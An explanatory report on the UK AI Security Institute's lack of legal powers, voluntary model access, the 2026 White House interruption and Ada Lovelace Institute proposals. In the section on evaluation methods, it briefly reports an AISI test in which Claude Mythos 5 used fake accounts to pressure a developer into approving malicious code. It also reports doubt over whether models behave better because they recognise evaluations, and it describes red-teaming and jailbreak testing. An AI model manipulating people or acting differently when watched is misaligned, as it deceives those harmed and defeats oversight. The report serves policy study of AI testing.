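# Michael Birtwistle on the powers and legal status of the UK AI Safety Institute

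## The UK's AI testing body and its lack of legal powers

Michael Birtwistle leads law and policy work at the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research institute on data and AI. He argues that the UK government has become good at monitoring the risks of advanced AI but has not given itself the powers to act on them. In a February 2024 statement, he called this approach "all eyes, no hands" and warned that without binding legislation it would remain "reliant on the goodwill of powerful AI companies" (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024).

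The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models for the British government, does much of the monitoring. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It focuses on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, though people disagree about where that boundary lies. It tries to test models before their release, which is called pre-deployment testing, but can do so only when the developer agrees. Birtwistle counted AISI among the government's "promising first steps" but criticised what the government had left out. The gap remains, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in November, in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and that giving it one would take legislation.

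Birtwistle is Associate Director for law and policy at the Ada Lovelace Institute, where his profile says he works on the legal and regulatory tools for governing AI and data, mainly in the UK and the EU. He still held the post in October 2025, when he appeared before Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2025). Before joining Ada, he led the regulatory workstream at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory unit inside government, where he wrote its *AI Barometer* and advised on government publications about AI governance. He had earlier worked on civil justice at the Law Society and on charities' role in public services at NCVO, an umbrella body for the voluntary sector.

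Birtwistle's own statements mostly concern AI regulation as a whole. They fit well with the detailed case for changing AISI, but that case, including the specific demands about AISI's powers, comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute as an organisation, mainly in *Safety first?* (2024).

### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and his technology secretary announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models that other companies build their products on. The government put £100 million into it and soon renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. The technology investor Ian Hogarth recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that when he arrived as chair in June 2023, the responsible department employed only one AI researcher.

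AI companies had some influence on the idea. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, traces AISI to a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them saying that AI was accelerating at a pace that surprised even them. AISI has since tested models from all three companies.

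Sunak announced the new body in November 2023 at an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The Taskforce's researchers became its first staff. The Taskforce's other jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and building up British AI capability, stayed with policy officials in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Ministers wrote in DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that AISI's purpose was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. It would evaluate models, do safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public. They wrote that it was "not a regulator" and would not determine government regulation.

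AISI had about two dozen researchers by February 2024 and more than 30 by May. The AI Security Institute now says it has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, and it describes itself as a startup inside government.

### What AISI is in law

AISI is a directorate, or division, of a government department. Its staff answer through senior officials to a minister, and it has no legal existence separate from the government's. Ministers created it without an Act of Parliament, by announcing in its founding paper that "as of today" the Taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute. They renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, also without an Act. Its funding is not guaranteed either, because DSIT promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade only if AISI showed that it still needed that much.

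Setting up the body without legislation was faster. The government went from announcing a taskforce to opening a permanent testing body in about seven months. Birtwistle told peers in October 2023 that a Bill published the next day would probably take months, if not years, to have effect. The disadvantage is that ministers can also reorganise the body quickly.

In July 2026, Andy Burnham abolished DSIT in his first days as Prime Minister. He merged it with the business department and returned responsibility for "digital" to the culture department, according to *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (Civil Service World, 2026). Seven weeks later, some parts of DSIT still had not been assigned to a department, Koopman reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (2026).

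It is unclear which department AISI now belongs to. The footer of its website still described it as part of DSIT when its directors published the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on 30 November, four months after DSIT had ceased to exist. AISI is most likely part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, though the evidence is only that the Cabinet Office now makes announcements about it. In September, the Cabinet Office announced a change in AISI's leadership in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In October, it led the publication, jointly with AISI, of *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

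A body with a statutory footing would be much harder to move around like this. An Act of Parliament establishes such a body and sets out its duties and independence, so a minister generally has to go back to Parliament to abolish it or change its job. Statutory powers are separate, and cover what the law lets a body demand or forbid, such as demanding to see a company's documents or keeping a product off the market.

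A public body can be set up by an Act of Parliament without having legal powers over companies, and vice versa. The Climate Change Act 2008 created the Climate Change Committee and requires ministers to respond to its progress reports, but the committee only advises and can't order an energy company to do anything. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), an agency of the health department, has no founding Act of its own, but it uses powers that the law gives to ministers to decide whether a company may sell a medicine.

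AISI has neither a statutory footing, which would restrain ministers, nor legal powers to bind developers. If Parliament made it permanent and independent without giving it those powers, AI companies would still be as free to turn its testers away as they are now.

Birtwistle has called in general terms for legislation covering both AI oversight bodies and companies' commitments. At a House of Lords hearing two weeks before AISI opened, he told peers that the institutions overseeing AI should be "on a legislative footing", which he thought would help them react quickly and hire experts (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He expected companies to make voluntary commitments at the coming summit, and said these should in due course become the basis of "a legal accountability framework". Katherine Holden of techUK, the technology industry's trade association,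 also wanted the government's planned central AI function to be independent, but pointed out that a statutory footing would require resources and parliamentary time.

### How a model reaches AISI

In 2023 Sunak announced that leading AI companies had pledged to give the Taskforce "priority access" to their systems. When AISI replaced the Taskforce, DSIT said only that it would seek the same access for the new body.

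Accounts of what the companies promised around the Bletchley summit differ somewhat. *Safety first?*, from the Ada Lovelace Institute, listed Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic as having committed to give AISI pre-release access to their latest models. AISI's progress report from the same month named Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and described an agreement among companies and 11 countries "to collaborate on safety evaluations". That is a looser commitment, since a company can collaborate on evaluations without handing over an unreleased model. The AI Safety Institute (2024) had used still weaker wording that February, writing that governments and companies at the summit "recognised the importance of collaborating on testing", which seems unlikely to be enforceable in court.

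AISI doesn't have the capacity to test every model, so its staff choose by estimating which ones are most likely to have harmful capabilities. In early 2024 they were using two rough proxies for this, the amount of computing power used to train the model and how widely available it would be.

The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) terms of access depend on what it can arrange with each developer. It lists a research memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind, for example. Such memoranda ordinarily record what both sides intend to do and leave either free to withdraw. Other governments can also affect access. The White House interrupted AISI's access for 17 days in autumn 2026. That would explain why the Cabinet Office, when it confirmed in October that AISI was evaluating the newest models, said this followed work with developers "and the US Government".

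In 2024, according to Ada, testers could usually only send prompts to the model through a programming interface, without seeing its training data. Two years later, the New York Times reported that AISI's researchers still received no information about how the top models are trained. AISI, however, claims on its website to have "privileged access" to developers' "development approaches". Some developers may share more than others, but an outsider can't assume that "access" means more than being able to prompt the finished model.

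The next step is the evaluation itself, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. AISI described several methods in February 2024:

- Automated question sets give a broad but shallow reading of a model's knowledge and show the experts where to dig. On one set of 101 microbiology questions, the accuracy of the language models AISI examined rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.
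- In red-teaming, specialists attack the model's safeguards and try to get answers it should refuse.
- Human uplift studies measure how much a model would help someone with bad intentions, compared with tools they already have, such as a search engine.
- Agent evaluations give the model tools and a goal and test how far it gets with little supervision.

The work has since become considerably more demanding. In spring 2026, according to The Star, AISI's red team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. In other tests, models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than the 20 or so hours a skilled human would need.

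AISI reports the problems it finds to developers. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told the New York Times. AISI does not guarantee that its feedback is accurate. It publishes only some of its results and keeps details of its methods confidential so that nobody can tune a model to pass its tests.

After AISI tests a model, the company decides whether to release it. AISI does not certify any model as safe, and DSIT's founding paper states that an evaluation is not "a pass/fail test". If AISI's staff found something alarming the day before a launch, they could warn the developer and ministers, but the developer could lawfully launch anyway. Ada also pointed out in 2024 that AISI cannot block a release or attach conditions to one, such as further testing.

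Anthropic's Mythos model is a good example of the system working, but with the company in charge. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but withheld it from the public, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. The work was useful, and security experts cited it widely. However, Anthropic had chosen both to withhold the model and to give AISI access.

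Ministers, much like their testers, rely on developers to cooperate voluntarily. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers that if they could not adequately control the risks, "do not release the system", but this was a request rather than an order. In his speech that day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), he also promised that the government would "legislate wherever necessary".

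### Why existing regulators do not fill the gap

The UK has deliberately chosen not to have a general AI law. In a White Paper in March 2023 the government left AI to more than 90 existing regulators, each applying a shared set of principles in its own field. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, told the Communications and Digital Committee that a language model writing poetry poses different risks from one recommending medical treatment, and that existing regulators might be best placed to deal with such differences. Birtwistle agreed that regulating close to the point of use has many advantages, but objected that most regulators can reach only the businesses using AI in their sector, while many of the risks come from decisions made earlier by the developer. The MHRA is one of the few that can also reach developers, but only within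 its field. It can tell a developer that a model must not discriminate when used in a medical device, but it can't require the same for everything else built on that model. The competition and data protection regulators can reach developers too, on competition, consumer protection and personal data. None of these regulators has a duty to check a frontier model for dangerous capabilities before its release. Some areas, such as recruitment and the administration of tax and benefits, have no dedicated regulator. Two years later Birtwistle told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the UK does regulate AI, "but only incidentally and not well".

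## Why voluntary access is held to be insufficient

Birtwistle doubted voluntary commitments before AISI existed, though he didn't oppose them. In October 2023 he told the Communications and Digital Committee that companies would keep releasing AI systems without formal regulation until Parliament passed a law. He said governments therefore needed to get "meaningful, detailed commitments from industry" at the Bletchley summit in the meantime. He also thought waiting would make AI harder to regulate, because an economy comes to depend on a technology once it is widely used. He said language models had gone from "impressive tech demos" to a part of search engines and office software within a year.

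Birtwistle compared AI with industries such as aviation, medicines and rail. He told peers that people trust planes not to fall out of the sky because the country properly equips and empowers the Civil Aviation Authority. A tester who needs the company's permission is in a much weaker position, because the public has to trust the company as well as the tester.

By February 2024 he was blunter. "Voluntary commitments to good practice are not enough," he said in his Ada Lovelace Institute statement, because only "hard rules enshrined in law" would push developers to comply and let regulators act. He said that the evidence showed this but cited none, so the claim rests mostly on his authority. His argument about timing is better. Ministers had said they might legislate once certain further conditions were met. Birtwistle replied that a law would probably take a year or more to pass. Systems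 like ChatGPT had needed about that long, he said, to leave the research lab and win users faster than any earlier digital product. Ministers should not wait "for companies to stop cooperating or for a Post Office-style scandal", he said. (The Post Office had prosecuted hundreds of its branch managers on the evidence of faulty accounting software.)

That argument concerns the drawbacks of waiting until cooperation has ended to start writing a law. It doesn't depend on anyone behaving badly, so AISI can't rebut it just by pointing to a good record of access.

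### Five objections to voluntary testing

Three months later, Ada applied the argument to AISI in *Safety first?*, a post that makes five complaints about voluntary testing. A law compelling access would fix some of them much better than others.

Developers can refuse access when it is voluntary. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the access it had requested to their latest models before release. The institute took this from press reports and didn't name the three. Compulsory access would solve this problem almost by definition, at least for companies that British courts can reach, because refusing would be illegal.

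Access was also shallow. Ada argued that without seeing the training data, testers struggle to judge whether a model might have dangerous abilities that nobody has thought to test for, or whether the developer could have removed the problem earlier. AISI's access has since deepened in at least one respect. Its *Incident Report*, from August 2026, explains that AISI runs its cyberattack tests with some of the models' safety filters switched off, which an ordinary customer can't do. A legal power could also let AISI demand the training data and documentation. That would help, but testers would still have an incomplete picture of a model's abilities, because the datasets are enormous and nobody can reliably infer abilities from them.

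The tested version may also differ from the one people use. Small changes to a product built on a model can alter its behaviour unpredictably and even override its safety features, and Ada feared a "bait-and-switch" in which AISI tested one version while billions of people used another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models openly describes a current example of two versions that differ. Anthropic released a single model as Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, and as Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, for vetted users. A test of Mythos 5.1 would show roughly what the underlying model can do, but not how well Fable 5.1's extra safeguards hold up. Parliament could require developers to hand over every version they release, including updates, but it would be harder to give AISI enough staff to test them all.

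Companies' interests shape the tests too. Many evaluators told Ada that current practice suited companies better than the public or regulators, because developers preferred to test for performance and for problems that might embarrass them. This is a fair complaint about tests that companies run or commission, but it applies less to AISI, which already designs its own.

Outside testers can depend more on a developer's goodwill. METR (2026), an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research before its release. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic (scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff), and had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. METR disclosed all of this,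 and Anthropic's review may have changed nothing important, but readers can't tell what the first draft said. Compulsory access would free a tester from having to keep the developer happy. Somebody would still have to decide what to test for. In medicine, Ada's preferred comparison, companies help regulators choose the measures used in a clinical trial, but the regulator has the final say.

Finally, a bad test result has no legal consequence. Ada likened this to testing drugs against standards set solely by the drug company, with regulators unable to refuse approval. A right of access would not change this, because AISI would need a separate power to stop a release. Ada wanted that power too, but it went too far when it wrote that testing is "only meaningful" with legal powers over what reaches the market, since developers have fixed flaws that AISI found without being legally required to.

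### Ada's study of evaluation methods

*Safety first?* drew on a larger study of AI evaluations that Ada published later in 2024. Its researchers had spoken to dozens of people who worked on evaluations in industry, civil society and academia, and to safety experts in fields such as pharmaceuticals. They found evaluations useful for exploring what a model can do, but not enough to show that it is safe.

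One reason is that developers can cheat by training a model on the questions that testers will ask, or by picking the tests on which it does well. IT Pro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* also quotes Andrew Strait, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, on the field's "lack of robust standards and practices". Existing tests were particularly bad at assessing effects on minority groups.

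The Ada Lovelace Institute sees a deeper problem in the fact that safety depends on how people use a system. Someone testing an aircraft engine knows fairly well what it will do for the next twenty years, but someone testing a general-purpose model doesn't know whether a customer will use it to build a recipe app or a medical adviser, so they learn very little about either product. Full access to the model would not change this. Ada proposed that AISI also work with sectoral regulators to test finished products where people use them.

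A newer difficulty is that models can sometimes recognise a test. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. AISI and Anthropic both found it the most aggressive model they had tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved them or because the models had noticed they were being evaluated. If Anthropic's full access to its own models didn't settle the matter, a law giving AISI the same access probably wouldn't either.

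Ada's interviews can show what practitioners distrust about their tools, but not how often a test misses a real danger. The findings also make Ada's legal demands harder to defend. According to UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI*, the study suggests that regulators might get powers to scrutinise models and block those that appear unsafe. Yet Strait warned in the same announcement against basing policy decisions on evaluations alone. If the tests are this unreliable, a regulator that relied on one could easily be wrong, whether it blocked a model or let it through. Ada's reply in *Safety first?* was that the tests would improve once regulators had real powers, because companies would then have to meet standards that someone else had set. This is a prediction, but it seems plausible, and medicine works in roughly this way.

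### AISI's record of access

Ada wrote *Safety first?* six months after AISI opened, when things were at a low point. They improved a good deal afterwards without any new law. In an early account of its methods, AISI reported publishing results for four language models and carrying out several pre-deployment tests. By April 2026 it had tested more than 30 models with companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and its findings had led to changes before release. The April 2026 details deserve some caution because they come from the UK Parliament by way of a Chinese news site, 凤凰网's *英国将加强网络防御，AI国务大臣呼吁人工智能企业加大安全保障力度* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri, drawing on the science department's annual report, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release.

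Safeguards have become stronger over the same period. AISI's December 2025 trends report found that the time its red team needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a trick that gets a model to answer almost any forbidden question, had risen about 40-fold, from minutes to hours. The developers would surely have made some of this progress without AISI, and nobody has measured how much of it came from AISI's feedback.

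This is the best evidence that voluntary access works, and it is fairly strong. Companies that had reportedly withheld their models in early 2024 were handing them over regularly two years later. They had good reason to, since AISI gives them an expert security review and can't punish them for what it finds. They might well be less willing to cooperate with a tester that could block a product.

AISI has not published a list of the models it asked for and didn't get, so thirty models could be nearly all of the important ones or a convenient selection. Outsiders also can't tell how serious the dozens of vulnerabilities were, or how many the developers fixed before release. A legal duty to share models would probably leave clearer evidence, because a refusal would then be an offence that somebody had to record.

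### The White House request

The most serious test of voluntary access came from Washington in autumn 2026, after warnings earlier that year. In June, the US Commerce Department restricted the export of Anthropic's newest models because it worried that users could get round their safeguards. Anthropic revoked access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in response to what Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called a "rare Commerce Department directive". The government later eased the restrictions. In July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed a CNBC report that AI companies now needed government approval for the partners they gave their most powerful models to. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

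Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, for a set of American organisations only, without first giving the model to AISI. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, this was the first time that had happened with an Anthropic model. AISI did test OpenAI's Astra, which came out the same week. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that British officials feared only Washington would end up reviewing frontier models.

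Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI only five weeks after AISI had caught the previous Mythos model misbehaving, and the timing looked awkward. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted on 9 September that Anthropic had not explained the exclusion or linked it to those findings. There is no evidence that Anthropic was retaliating against AISI, and the American government's wishes soon emerged as a better explanation. Still, a company may withhold a model from AISI without giving any reason, so outsiders had to guess at Anthropic's.

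A better explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the US did this with every new frontier model "because they're American companies". If that was the policy, either US officials had already finished testing Astra when AISI tested it, or they had not applied the policy evenly.

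The request seems to have covered ordinary commercial products as well as restricted ones. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) linked it to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which all launched on 22 September.

The White House reversed course on 11 October, after lobbying by Narayan, the AI minister. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between the first press reports of the request and of its withdrawal. The wait for Mythos 5.1 was longer, at nearly six weeks from its launch.

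The restored access also gave Britain no right to test models. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), in The Straits Times, reported that American developers could now share models with AISI "without running afoul" of the Trump administration. The White House had dropped its objection, and the companies were again free to decide whether to share them. Narayan was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but in an interview cited by Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, he warned that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how long any such outcome would last.

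On the day he announced the restored access, Narayan told Parliament that the government "cannot rely solely on" AI companies to judge how dangerous their own products are and to control those dangers (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Birtwistle had been making a similar argument since 2023.

### What a power to compel would have changed

If Parliament had already passed a law requiring developers to let AISI test frontier models before selling them in Britain, it would have made the most difference for the models launched on 22 September. The White House had made a request that, as far as anyone has reported, had no legal force. OpenAI and Anthropic could have replied that British law left them no choice, which would have been much easier than telling a president they did not want to help.

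The Americans wanted to go first, but a company could have satisfied both governments by finishing the US review, then giving the model to AISI, and launching in Britain last. This is the most likely outcome. AISI would have tested the models before the British public got them, and British customers would have waited longer than American ones.

Mythos 5.1 is a harder case because Anthropic wasn't offering it to British customers, so a rule about selling products in Britain would not have applied to it. However, Anthropic did release Fable 5.1, the same model with tighter safeguards, for general use. Assuming Anthropic sold Fable 5.1 in Britain, a law that covered the underlying model could have extended to Mythos 5.1, whereas one limited to the finished product would have given AISI only the version whose safeguards block the dangerous abilities.

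A binding American order could still block AISI's access to a model. Washington showed in June that it could cut off foreign users, and a company facing conflicting American and British demands would almost certainly obey the law that governs its headquarters. Britain could fine the company or bar it from the market, but AISI still wouldn't have the model. Informal pressure from Washington can also influence companies. Axios reported that in June Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the company would limit its next release after the administration asked it to, though he said this was "not our preferred long term model".

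A legal power would probably have helped against the request of September 2026, but it would have failed against an order like the one in June. Birtwistle described a somewhat different danger in 2024. He worried about relying on the goodwill of companies "like Microsoft, Google and Meta", and he was right that access on those terms was fragile. But the interruption came from a foreign government with a hold over the companies, and a British statute is less effective against a superpower than against an unwilling company.

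Researchers at the University of Oxford had drawn a different lesson from the June restrictions, telling MPs in July that Britain could not count on continued access to frontier models that other countries develop and host, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). They estimated that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only around 0.1%. They proposed bringing more of that capacity under British control and building advanced models jointly with countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea. Parliament could pass an access law in one or two years, while the Oxford plan would take many years and a great deal of money. But the plan would give Britain a frontier model that the US government couldn't withhold.

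## The legal powers proposed and who should hold them

In *Safety first?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed several legal powers that went well beyond a right to test models, and Parliament could grant some without the others. Ada published the post as an organisation, but All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* cites it as the work of "Davies, Strait and Birtwistle", so Birtwistle very probably helped to write it. He has been less specific when speaking under his own name.

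### Four different powers

A power to compel access would oblige developers to hand over their models for testing, but they could still release a model whatever the tests found. This is the mildest of the proposals, because the leading companies already agree to let AISI test many of their models.

Ada also wanted AISI and other regulators to be able to demand training data and documentation. Developers would find this harder to accept, since they treat their training data as a trade secret and copyright owners would want to see it. Ada would also have required developers to report their estimated energy and water use and the labour practices in their supply chains. A government may have good reasons to collect this information, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether a model can plan a cyberattack, and including it would make a safety law easier to criticise as overreach.

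A regulator with the power to set conditions could require a company to test a model further or add a particular safeguard before releasing it. Regulators would probably use this power the most, because few tests will show that a model is either harmless or too dangerous to release at all.

Finally, Ada wanted powers to block dangerous models and to withdraw unsafe products from sale. A regulator has to predict harm to block a model, but it can often justify a withdrawal by citing harm that has already happened. Ada gave voice cloning as an example of a product that might be too unsafe, saying it was already enabling widespread fraud. AISI would not normally test voice cloners, since they don't have to be frontier models, but Ada also wanted it to look beyond frontier models.

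### The comparison with medicines

Ada took the idea of blocking releases mainly from pre-market approval in medicine, under which a company may not sell a drug until a regulator has accepted the evidence for its safety. The company has to produce that evidence, so it has a strong reason to run good trials. Ada thought approval powers would give AI regulators the same leverage over developers.

Birtwistle made a similar comparison in October 2025 to the MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights. According to the uncorrected transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), Lord Sewell asked him whether Britain shouldn't just take some risks with AI and trust that things would turn out well. Birtwistle replied that people's trust comes from good safety regimes, a point he had made to peers about planes in 2023 and now applied to medicines and food as well. Kevin Fong,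 a doctor and broadcaster who appeared with him, said today's medicines rules grew out of the thalidomide disaster of the 1950s and early 1960s.

The comparison with medicines is imperfect, though, because a drug regulator weighs the benefit to patients with a particular illness against the side effects, while a general-purpose model has no fixed use, as Ada had stressed. An AI regulator would more likely check for a few dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and approve the model if its safeguards seemed adequate. These checks would be worth having, but the public would learn much less from them than from a medicine licence.

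Ada proposed to enforce access by making it a condition of operating in the UK, "a market of nearly 70 million people". It wrote that Britain could do this alone but should try to align its rules with those of the United States and the European Union. As a precedent, Sarah Kiden of the University of Southampton told the human rights committee that Apple had resisted the EU's demand that new phones use the standard USB-C charging port, then complied to keep selling there. But the EU has several times as many customers as Britain, and changing a charging port is simpler than delaying a frontier model.

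Ada estimated that an established safety regulator typically needs more than £100 million a year, and that regulating AI might cost more because of the expense of skilled staff and computing power. AISI now receives about two-thirds of that £100 million, though it has no regulatory work. Ada suggested that industry might have to pay for regulation through fees or levies, as drug companies and banks do.

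### An invented model under both systems

Suppose an American company has trained a model called Heron. Under the present system, the company agrees to let AISI test it for two weeks before launch. AISI's staff find that Heron will help a user break into a water company's control systems if the user words the request in a certain way, and the company fixes this. Two days before the launch, AISI's staff find another wording that works. The company has already announced the date, so it releases Heron and promises to fix the problem later. AISI can warn ministers and the water companies, but it can't delay the launch.

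Under Ada's 2024 proposal, the company would have to submit Heron and its documentation before selling it in Britain. AISI would find the same two problems and could block the British launch until the company had fixed the second one and AISI had retested the model. If a third problem emerged later, AISI could order the company to withdraw Heron from the British market.

This would protect British customers from some faulty products but do less to prevent cyberattacks. If the company launched Heron everywhere except Britain, an attacker abroad could still use it against a British water company. Ada's system would prevent that only if the company wanted British customers enough to fix the model for everyone. If the company had published Heron's weights, the numbers that make up the model, anyone could keep running a copy after a withdrawal order.

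### From AISI to a dedicated regulator

In May 2024, Ada wanted AISI and sectoral regulators to share the new powers. AISI would become a kind of regulator, deciding whether the models it tested could be released.

In August 2025, Ada set out five tests for a future AI bill. According to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025), they covered who decides what "safe AI" means, how the government could know that a system is safe to deploy, and what regulators could do to intervene, among other questions. These are sensible questions, and they leave open which body should have the powers.

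In his recommendations to the human rights committee two months later, Birtwistle called for rules for the companies building AI, including requirements to meet before a product goes on sale and powers to remove products from the market. He also wanted ministers to give existing regulators more money and wider powers. He did not ask for AISI to become the regulator, and mentioned it mainly to criticise the government for narrowing the institute's remit.

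He was also more flexible about timing than *Safety first?* had been. He suggested that ministers could take powers to remove products from the market and hold them "in reserve", without necessarily imposing requirements on companies before launch. Parliament could also pass a framework law that set up the necessary institutions and let them write detailed rules later, as it had done for self-driving vehicles. A framework law seems to suit AI better than fixing every test in an Act, since the tests change every few months.

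By July 2026 Ada had settled on a dedicated regulator. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarised Ada's new report, which proposed that the regulator could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when it identified harm. Ada praised AISI's "world-class technical capacity" but said it was disconnected from regulatory action. Presumably AISI would keep testing models and the regulator would act on the results.

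The new plan partly answers an objection that the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former prime minister, raised two years earlier in *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024). After consulting people from industry, universities and civil society, the institute called for AISI to have a statutory footing and more independence from ministers, but warned that making it a regulator would undermine its position as a trusted technical body.

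The paper suggested the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of health data, as a model. The guardian has statutory independence and issues guidance, while the Information Commissioner's Office enforces the law. The paper also warned against delaying AISI's independence. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, where Birtwistle used to work, was supposed to become independent but never did, and the paper said this had made it less effective.

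The Tony Blair Institute accepted that frontier AI might eventually need a new regulator, and that ministers could hold interim powers. It also wanted AISI to share information with existing regulators so that those regulators could hold developers to account. The two organisations therefore disagreed less than their headlines implied, especially after Ada stopped asking for AISI to make the decisions itself.

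A separate regulator would not fully solve the trust problem, because companies would know that AISI's findings could reach the regulator. British officials seem to share this worry. Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, relayed a Guardian report that officials feared a new regulator could cause AISI to lose its early access to American models.

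Parliament could handle this as aviation does, by giving AISI a legal right to test models and leaving decisions about their release to another body. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch has a legal right to wreckage and records, but it doesn't assign blame and can't ground an airline. The Civil Aviation Authority makes that decision. Companies might become a little more guarded with AISI, but they could no longer refuse to let it test their models.

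### The promised AI bill

Before the 2024 election, Labour promised to introduce "binding regulation" on the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, a pledge Ada's Imogen Parker quotes in *Great (public) expectations* (2025). By that September, the new government was drafting a bill. The Tony Blair Institute cited press reports that the bill would make the companies' existing voluntary commitments legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day.

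Even that bill might not have guaranteed AISI access to models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies had promised to assess the risks of their models, set limits on acceptable risk, explain how they would stay within those limits and plan for what to do if they couldn't. A company could keep these promises without showing a model to AISI. The bill would have helped AISI's testers only if ministers had also included the earlier pledges of access.

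The government never introduced the bill. MLex's *UK businesses could see an AI bill by April 2026* reported that Ada was still expecting a consultation in late October 2025, which would have allowed a draft bill by April or May 2026. On 29 October Birtwistle told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that, if the rumours were right, the consultation had slipped to the new year. The government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", and he thought it would be too narrow to deal with systems like ChatGPT.

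Ministers avoided saying whether AISI would get legal powers. When an MP asked in July 2025, the minister Feryal Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that most AI systems should be "regulated at the point of use" by existing expert regulators. When a peer asked in October whether AISI would take on binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd of Effra (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave much the same answer and added that data protection, competition and equality laws already applied to AI.

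Both ministers had a good argument about most AI systems, which Birtwistle had largely accepted in 2023, but the questions were about AISI, which tests the small number of models that other companies build on. The day after Lloyd's answer, Birtwistle repeated to the committee his objection that most regulators can't reach the developers of those models, and gave the example of a bias that spreads from a large model to everything built on it. He called the lack of rules for developers "the major gap in our regulatory system".

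He also argued that regulation need not slow AI down. He said businesses and public bodies need somebody to tell them what is allowed as well as what isn't, and gave police facial recognition as an example. A court ruled one force's use of it unlawful in 2020 and explained what would make it lawful. Five years later, police forces were complaining that the law was still too unclear for them to use the technology. The example is a useful reply to the assumption that having no AI law is always best for business, but it provides little evidence about whether a power to block frontier models would speed anything up.

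Birtwistle could also claim public support. In polling by Ada and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% of people said regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up 10 percentage points from two years earlier. He said more than 88% wanted regulators, rather than private companies, to have powers to stop harm. People answering such questions don't have to consider that they might lose access to a product they like, so the figures are better evidence of support for regulation in general than for any particular scheme.

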